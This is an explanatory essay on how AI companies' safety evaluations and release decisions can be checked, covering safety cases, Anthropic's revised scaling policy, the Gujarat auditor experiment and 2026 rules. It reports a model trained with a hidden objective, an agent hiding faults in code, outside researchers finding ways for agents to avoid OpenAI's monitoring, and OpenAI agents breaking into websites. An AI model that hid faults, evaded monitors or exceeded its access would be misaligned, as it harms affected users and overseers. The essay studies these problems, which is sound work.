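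A company could mix a new model's answers with an old model's and hide which model wrote each one until graders have decided every doubtful case. This would keep graders from singling out the new model's bad results for a second look. They might still recognise its style, so the company should also withhold the running totals.

Physicists sometimes test the analysts as well. In 2010, a few members of the teams searching for gravitational waves secretly added a false signal to the data, and their colleagues drafted a paper about it before learning the truth. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.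 A planted fault shows whether evaluators can find a problem of that kind, though natural faults may be harder to find.

*Advance registration* means recording the test, the method of analysis and the pass mark before collecting any data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large US government-funded trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other things also changed around 2000, including the care that patients in the comparison groups received, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

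Anthropic registered its criteria for one biology trial, but it moved away from fixed tests in its general policy. Since October 2024, it has required an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of "prespecified evaluations", according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company found that fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

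That is a good reason not to keep a test unchanged for years, but it does not rule out doing so for the few weeks of a single evaluation. Evaluators who think of a better test halfway through can still run it, provided they report both results and say which came first.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod aircraft

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The engineers define "adequately safe" and "routine use", then divide the claim into one claim for each known hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection). They keep dividing until test results or other evidence can support each claim directly.

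Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that a team told to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Many teams also finish the design before they write the safety case, so acting on a serious doubt would be expensive. According to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blogger's report of one of Leveson's talks, she thinks using hazard analysis to prove safety is futile and wants engineers to put the effort into safety requirements at the design stage.

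In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) argued that a prescribed process avoids confirmation bias because engineers cannot choose which evidence to show the regulator. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why this bias had not then crippled civil aviation, where manufacturers' own engineers check designs for the regulator. The 737 MAX investigation later provided a partial answer, since many of those engineers at Boeing reported undue pressure. The investigation also counts against Leveson's remedy, because an engineer could follow every prescribed rule and still approve a dangerous aircraft.

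Both sides most often cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

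The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to search hard for faults, even when they are writing a long document.

Leveson's criticism fits these facts well, but some accounts go further than the inquiry did. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the inquiry saw the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and saved the aircraft. He condemned how people had prepared the aircraft's safety case but still believed in the purpose of safety cases. We cannot tell from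 one accident whether safety cases prevent more harm than they hide.

### Putting the doubts into the case

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject the criticism that engineers write them only at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hawkins proposes that engineers search for challenges after dividing each claim, before continuing. A challenge can be a *rebuttal*, which is evidence that the claim is false, or *undercutting*, which attacks the reasoning behind the claim without showing it to be false.

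Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a beginner break into a hospital's network, because the model failed all 50 of its hacking tests. If a beginner has already done so with the model's help, that rebuts the claim. The argument is undercut if the testers never gave the model the software tools a real attacker would have, because its failures are then weak evidence. The team would then have to repeat the tests with those tools or make a weaker claim.

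Hawkins illustrates this method with the insulin pump but does not compare it with ordinary practice. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research that describes keeping confirmation bias out of a safety case as extremely difficult, or even impossible. Having someone other than the system's designers write the challenges might help, although colleagues may share the designers' blind spots.

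Calculating confidence numerically does not solve the problem either. If a case needs ten claims to be true and each has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all ten are true is 60 percent if they are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

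Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most proposals focus on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, while an aircraft engine is safe partly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. One published sketch cites evidence for its claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision. They also discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence.

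Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. A company could still use both to test its own reasoning, since a reader who sees two opposing arguments can more easily notice what each leaves out.

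Even when a safety case is sound, the person who approves the release may not understand it, especially if an AI model wrote much of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision makers show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and whether it matters, and treat any lingering unease as a reason to look for a flaw. OpenAI could have done this when its testers felt that GPT-4o was "slightly off".

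The team tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The danger is that the agent might secretly work against the company. Looking for doubts in the case led the team to withdraw an inherited justification about human oversight and raise three problems of timing. The company might respond too slowly after detecting trouble, the agent might become more capable in the meantime, and its code might already be in robots that customers have bought.

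Barrett and colleagues also applied the method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, so people who warn about AI can examine their own reasoning with it too. The team concluded that the method could be applied to both cases, but did not try its tests of understanding on any decision maker. Nobody yet knows whether executives who passed the tests would make better decisions.

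### When a company changes its own rules

Advance commitments work only while the company keeps them. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model for safety reasons in only two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.

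- If Anthropic clearly leads all its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses that lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

In other situations, Anthropic may go ahead but must publish its reasoning in regular Risk Reports. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its trust must both approve the report.

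Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. According to Futurism, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

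Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds a reason about engineers' judgment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing a higher threshold would have required a pause that could badly damage the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This is one insider's impression, and he has a conflict of interest because he is married to the company's president.

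The pressure is easy to express as a formula. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a company *C*, and failing to declare one that it really has crossed costs *H* on average. A company that cares only about its own costs will declare the threshold crossed if its probability is greater than

*C* ÷ *H*

A missed danger might cost a company $400 million. If declaring a model dangerous triggers a pause that costs $200 million, the company will wait until the probability of danger exceeds 50 percent. If the declaration leads only to $20 million of extra tests and safeguards, the company will make it at 5 percent. A milder rule can therefore make assessments more honest, but they then do less to stop a dangerous model.

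Critics mostly accept that Anthropic faced a real problem, but object to how it had presented its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the change early but argues that it broke commitments people had relied on. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling an earlier sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for the promise.

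Anthropic's old promise to pause was always conditional. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an escape clause let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But they think dropping the promise makes a dangerous release more likely, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

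The old policy changed Anthropic's behavior when the requirements were achievable. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without a policy like it. In May 2025, the company activated protections against such misuse while still unsure whether they were necessary. The company abandoned the commitment where keeping it could have meant stopping for years while competitors continued.

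Critics can also commit themselves in advance. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to find a reason to proceed no matter how great the risk, and has promised to admit the error publicly if the company ever makes a long and costly pause. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, so anyone who wants to hold the company to a commitment has to check which version was in force at the time.

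### One release decision, step by step

Suppose that a company has built a coding agent and worries that it might occasionally hide a fault in a customer's program on purpose. The company could combine the methods like this:

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Engineers separately list possible harms, then merge their lists. | Plausible. Most tests of separate work concern estimates, not lists of hazards. |
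| The team registers the test, the pass mark, the grounds for excluding a run and what happens after a failure. | Indirect evidence from medicine. |
| Each engineer writes down the chance that the agent will fail, then the group discusses the estimates and everyone revises. | Tested in forecasting groups. |
| The team holds a premortem about a disastrous release. | Tested for its effect on confidence, but only plausible as a way to find real faults. |
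| Graders judge the runs without knowing which agent produced them. One agent has a planted fault. | Long used in physics. Researchers have tried planted faults on a small scale in AI. |
| The team writes a safety case, and someone outside it adds the strongest objections. | Listing weaknesses worked for negotiators. For safety cases it is plausible. |
| The executive who decides explains the case and its weakest point without notes. | Plausible only. |
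| The company scores everyone's forecasts after the test and again six months after release. | Scoring shows who was accurate. Most tests of training forecasters concern world events. |

The team registers 300 attempts and a pass mark of no deliberate faults. An agent that hides a fault in 1 percent of its programs would still pass about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The team also registers that it will not release the agent if it fails. During the Challenger teleconference, the burden of proof shifted to the people arguing against launch. Registering the rule settles that burden in advance, so nobody has to prove the agent is dangerous the evening before release.

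The graders find one deliberate fault. An engineer notices that the testing software crashed during that attempt and proposes running all 300 again. The crash may have caused the strange result, but the registered rules allow an exclusion only if a crash prevented the agent from finishing, and this crash came after the agent had finished. If the company repeated the test until the agent passed, up to ten times in total, an agent with the same one-in-a-hundred fault would pass about 40 percent of the time.

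## Which rules limit the effect of conflicts of interest?

A company that adopts blind grading or advance registration can also drop it. Rules on conflicts of interest target the interest itself. They may require people to disclose it, give it up, or stay out of decisions it could affect. Disclosure is by far the most common requirement. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. Disclosure takes little effort and lets people keep the interest that caused the concern.

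### Does disclosure help?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who were paid more for high estimates exaggerated more when this incentive was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the advice, but usually too little.

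Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some may feel morally entitled to look after themselves once they have warned the listener. Others may exaggerate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest could leave a board worse informed, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true chance that a model has a dangerous ability is 20 percent. An evaluator who owns shares in the company reports 15 percent, and the board accepts the figure because it doesn't know about the shares. If the evaluator has to declare the shares, they might report 8 percent instead, which the board raises to 12 to allow for bias. The board's estimate is then 8 percentage points too low instead of 5, even though it knows about the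 conflict. Disclosure helps only if the listener's extra correction is larger than the extra bias in the adviser's report.

Later experiments differ on how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure in some experiments. They doubt that the favourable results apply to medicine, because disclosure worked best when the laboratory made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was deliberately lying. An engineer who has convinced themselves that a model is safe isn't lying, so listeners may not realise how much to discount the engineer's assurances.

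Reputation may instead limit some of the effect of conflicts of interest. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This depends on what clients want. Someone guessing the value of a jar wants an accurate adviser, whereas a company that needs a safety report before a launch may prefer a lenient one.

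Disclosure still helps when readers can check the claim themselves or ask someone else. The critics of Chatbot Arena disclosed their ties to a competitor, and anyone who distrusted them could redo their calculations. Readers cannot check a safety evaluation this way if it rests on confidential evidence.

### Keeping people with a stake out of the decision

A stricter rule is *recusal*, which bars anyone with an interest in a decision from taking part in it. Judges, for example, step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own. Another is to ban the interest itself. US rules forbid accountants to own shares in the companies they audit.

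Recusal is awkward inside an AI company because most of the people who understand a new model own company shares or options. If they all stepped aside, people who knew little about the model would make the decision. A company can avoid this by letting shareholding engineers supply the evidence and their estimates while someone without shares decides.

When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in that arm, and that only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the organisation's mission. OpenAI has since replaced that structure. In 2024, OpenAI said that its board's safety and security committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic relies on disinterested trustees, who elect most of its board.

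These arrangements subject the executives who decide on releases to oversight, but still let them own shares. A company could also exchange its employees' shares for a fund that tracks the whole stock market. The engineer in the earlier example, who stood to lose about $477,000 from a three-month delay, would then lose almost nothing. The exchange would have to include unvested shares, and promotion would still be at stake. The exchange would also remove the engineer's financial reason to fear a disastrous release, so the company would need to reward accurate forecasts separately.

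No one has properly tested any of these rules at an AI company. The best evidence on changing the conflicting interest itself comes from factories in western India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its more heavily polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. When the system began in 1996, the state's High Court added safeguards. Auditors need certification every two years, a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

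For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test what would happen if the plants lost that power. Before the experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Ordinary plants paid about $480 on average, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost around $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

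The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random fifth of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
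- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as legal. For airborne particles, they reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors also put 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

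The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, which would leave around 5 percent of readings falsely reported as compliant. Some distortion remained, since auditors still reported too many plants just under the limit for particles. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

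The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, because an honest report put the worst polluters at much greater risk of a severe penalty than moderate polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

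The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on false reports. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

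The researchers also cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not assign its timing at random. They expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not spot-checked could pocket the money, and one who was spot-checked but still needed plants to rehire them would have reason to stay lenient. The experiment lasted only two years, too short to show whether the engineers doing the checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

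According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator reformed the state's audit system in 2015 and required random assignment of auditors.

### Who checks an AI company?

An AI company that hires its own evaluator is in much the same position as a plant under Gujarat's old system. So are most companies that hire auditors of any kind, since Duflo and colleagues did not know of a single market in which the party under audit doesn't directly hire the auditor. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report, which criticised the company's staff survey, differs from both versions of the Gujarat system:

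| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's reformed system | METR's review for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| What does the checker receive? | A fee from the plant | A flat fee from a central fund, later with a bonus for accuracy | Companies give METR access to models and tokens |
| What can the checker examine? | The plant's emissions | The plant's emissions | The report and the unpublished evidence that Anthropic shares |
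| Who checks the checker? | The regulator, in theory | Engineers who repeat a fifth of the measurements | Readers of METR's published reasoning |
| Can the company stop the report? | Some plants filed none | Some plants filed none | Yes, Anthropic had a veto |

#### Choice and payment

METR published objections that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, so it would be unfair to compare it to an auditor who invents measurements. But an evaluator can depend on a company without taking a fee. METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have provided the access and tokens it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could offer less access next time, and an evaluator without access to the newest models could report much less.

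Random assignment would remove that threat, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets like this. A regulator could pick an evaluator at random from an approved list, appoint it for three years, and pay it from a levy on the companies. The evaluator could not then lose the work or the fee for reporting bad news.

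Spot checks would need some adapting. An auditor who gains *G* from a false report and loses *L* if caught has a financial reason to be honest only if

*qL* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of being caught. If engineers check one reading in five, the loss must be more than five times the gain. An auditor who falsifies ten readings is in greater danger, since the chance that at least one of them gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. An AI evaluator may write only one or two major reports a year, so checking a fifth of the reports would leave most evaluators unchecked for years. It would be better for a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests inside every report.

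Gujarat's auditors often seem to have deliberately made up their numbers. The greater worry about AI evaluators is that they will sincerely interpret a doubtful result in a client's favour. The forensic experts who thought they were working for the prosecution or the defence did this even though they got no bonus for helping their side. Assigning evaluators at random addresses this bias only if they also stop thinking of the company as their client. Paying them for accuracy may help less than it did in Gujarat, because rewards for accurate predictions did not stop the negotiators in the motorcycle case from favouring their own side.

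#### Access

An independent evaluator can still miss a problem if it has too little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI gave the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research six days of access. Nolan reports that critics considered this too little time and access to investigate properly.

Outside researchers have found more during longer visits. In October 2026, METR reported on three weeks of tests in which one of its researchers and one from Redwood had deep access to the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. An outsider who could only send questions to a finished model could not have found these problems. OpenAI now monitors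 reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

AI companies say they want to be more open to outside evaluation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called it a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic also said in September that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices.

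#### Publication

To its credit, Anthropic did not use its veto to block METR's criticism, but the public cannot infer much about other reviews from one that was published. Suppose companies commission ten reviews under such agreements, four are damning, and the companies block two of those four. Readers then see eight reviews, of which two, or 25 percent, are damning, when the true figure is 40 percent, even if everything published is honest. The same publication bias distorted the evidence on antidepressants. Registration is again a partial remedy, because if evaluators announced each review when it began, readers would at least notice the ones that were never published.

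A company can also control what a reviewer's readers learn by leaving evidence out. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the Risk Report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

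METR has tried a better arrangement in reviewing Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning the danger that a model might secretly work against its developer or users. Anthropic provided the unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and again in February 2026, when METR's review covered the redactions (METR, 2026). An evaluator who has read the hidden passages can tell the public whether they would change the conclusion without revealing what they contain. This still assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive the evaluator, who sees only the documents the company provides.

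### The rules in December 2026

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no law enforces them.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies have since agreed to several, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

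The companies will choose the auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. A company could also agree with its auditor on a narrow scope that leaves out its worst risks, and customers might take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties beforehand and submit to independent quality checks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and could profit from such standards, but readers can check the criticism against the accord's text.

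Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord may still do some good. An auditor chosen by the company can catch honest mistakes, and a board committee that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim later that nobody told it. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's senior managers never heard of Thiokol's objections.

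#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new model. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require companies to use any.

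Developers must also tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that hijacks a website but hurts nobody may therefore fall outside the definition. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

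The fine for a violation can be up to $1 million, which is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Embarrassment and lawsuits are therefore probably stronger deterrents.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks to society and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million.

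A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to use independent external evaluators for these models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The company normally still chooses the evaluator.

The Act also has a provision closer to Gujarat's reform. If a company's information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company then chooses neither the evaluator nor the questions. This investigative power does not provide for routine audits of every model. Gujarat's experience suggests that the power will change companies' behaviour only if they expect bad findings to have consequences.

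### Whom does whistleblower law protect?

All these rules rely on someone inside the company passing on bad news. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers drew attention to how little protection such people may have.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says existing law protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they report internally or to the government or law enforcement. It does not generally protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. Bullock knows of no law that would cover a disclosure to an external AI safety organisation and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

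There are reasons to let employees disclose material to public authorities but not to private groups. A public authority can demand documents, must follow rules about handling secrets, and answers to elected officials. A private group may be expert and well-meaning, but a law that let employees give it anything would also let them give the same material to a group that is careless or funded by a competitor. The drawback is that officials may lack the expertise to understand a technical warning, while the people who would understand it best work for organisations the law doesn't cover.

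Another gap in general whistleblower law is that it mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a model that colleagues consider dangerous may be legal. SB 53 partly fills this gap in California. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

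But this part of the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not be covered. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

EU law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report to their employer or to an authority. It also protects people who go public if an authority has failed to act on their report, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A private conversation with a safety organisation doesn't fit well as either a report or a public disclosure.

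An employee with permission to talk to an evaluator may not need whistleblower protection, but does need to know what that permission covers. The three OpenAI researchers say they did not go beyond what their jobs required, and OpenAI disagrees. A written list of what staff may share with each evaluator would prevent some of these disputes. So would a rule against firing employees for answering an approved evaluator's questions in good faith.

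### Secrecy and OpenAI's rogue agents

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety information confidential. A description of how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker, or a future model, avoid the monitoring. If an agent has exploited a flaw in someone else's website, publishing the details before the owner repairs it would make it easier for others to exploit it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. And engineers may write more frankly about their mistakes if they expect their memos to stay private.

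These reasons justify withholding details, sometimes for a limited time. They are much weaker reasons for not disclosing that an incident happened, and OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that outsiders shouldn't leave that choice to the company.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Koch writes that OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, and the public learned of the hijacking from independent researchers. Accounts differ on how long OpenAI kept quiet. Nolan says the company reportedly knew for months, while Koch says it kept at least one incident quiet for weeks. Later reports described agents that targeted an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Around the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

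OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure, and Altman said the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Koch and two co-authors help AI whistleblowers and have a cause to promote, but the order of events in the Hugging Face case doesn't depend on their opinion. The delays could have innocent explanations. Investigators may have needed time to work out what the agents had done, and a company dealing with over 100 affected organisations might reasonably warn them before telling the public. But a company that hoped the story would never come out would have behaved in much the same way, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without its internal records.

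The delays also weaken the safety case for other models. A company that argues its agents are under control because few incidents are known is relying on a count that it largely controls. If outsiders discover incidents independently, they can estimate how complete the count is from the share the company had already disclosed. OpenAI had disclosed neither the Hugging Face incident nor the German wiki incident before outsiders discovered them. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that OpenAI's public list was incomplete.

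Software security offers a workable compromise. Researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the owner privately, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the owner is ready. An AI company could similarly tell a regulator about an incident within days, warn the victims, and publish a short account by a fixed date. An independent evaluator could confirm that any remaining redactions protect security and not the company's reputation. The EU's code of practice already sets a five-day deadline for telling the regulator about a serious cybersecurity breach, but it does not require the company to tell the public.
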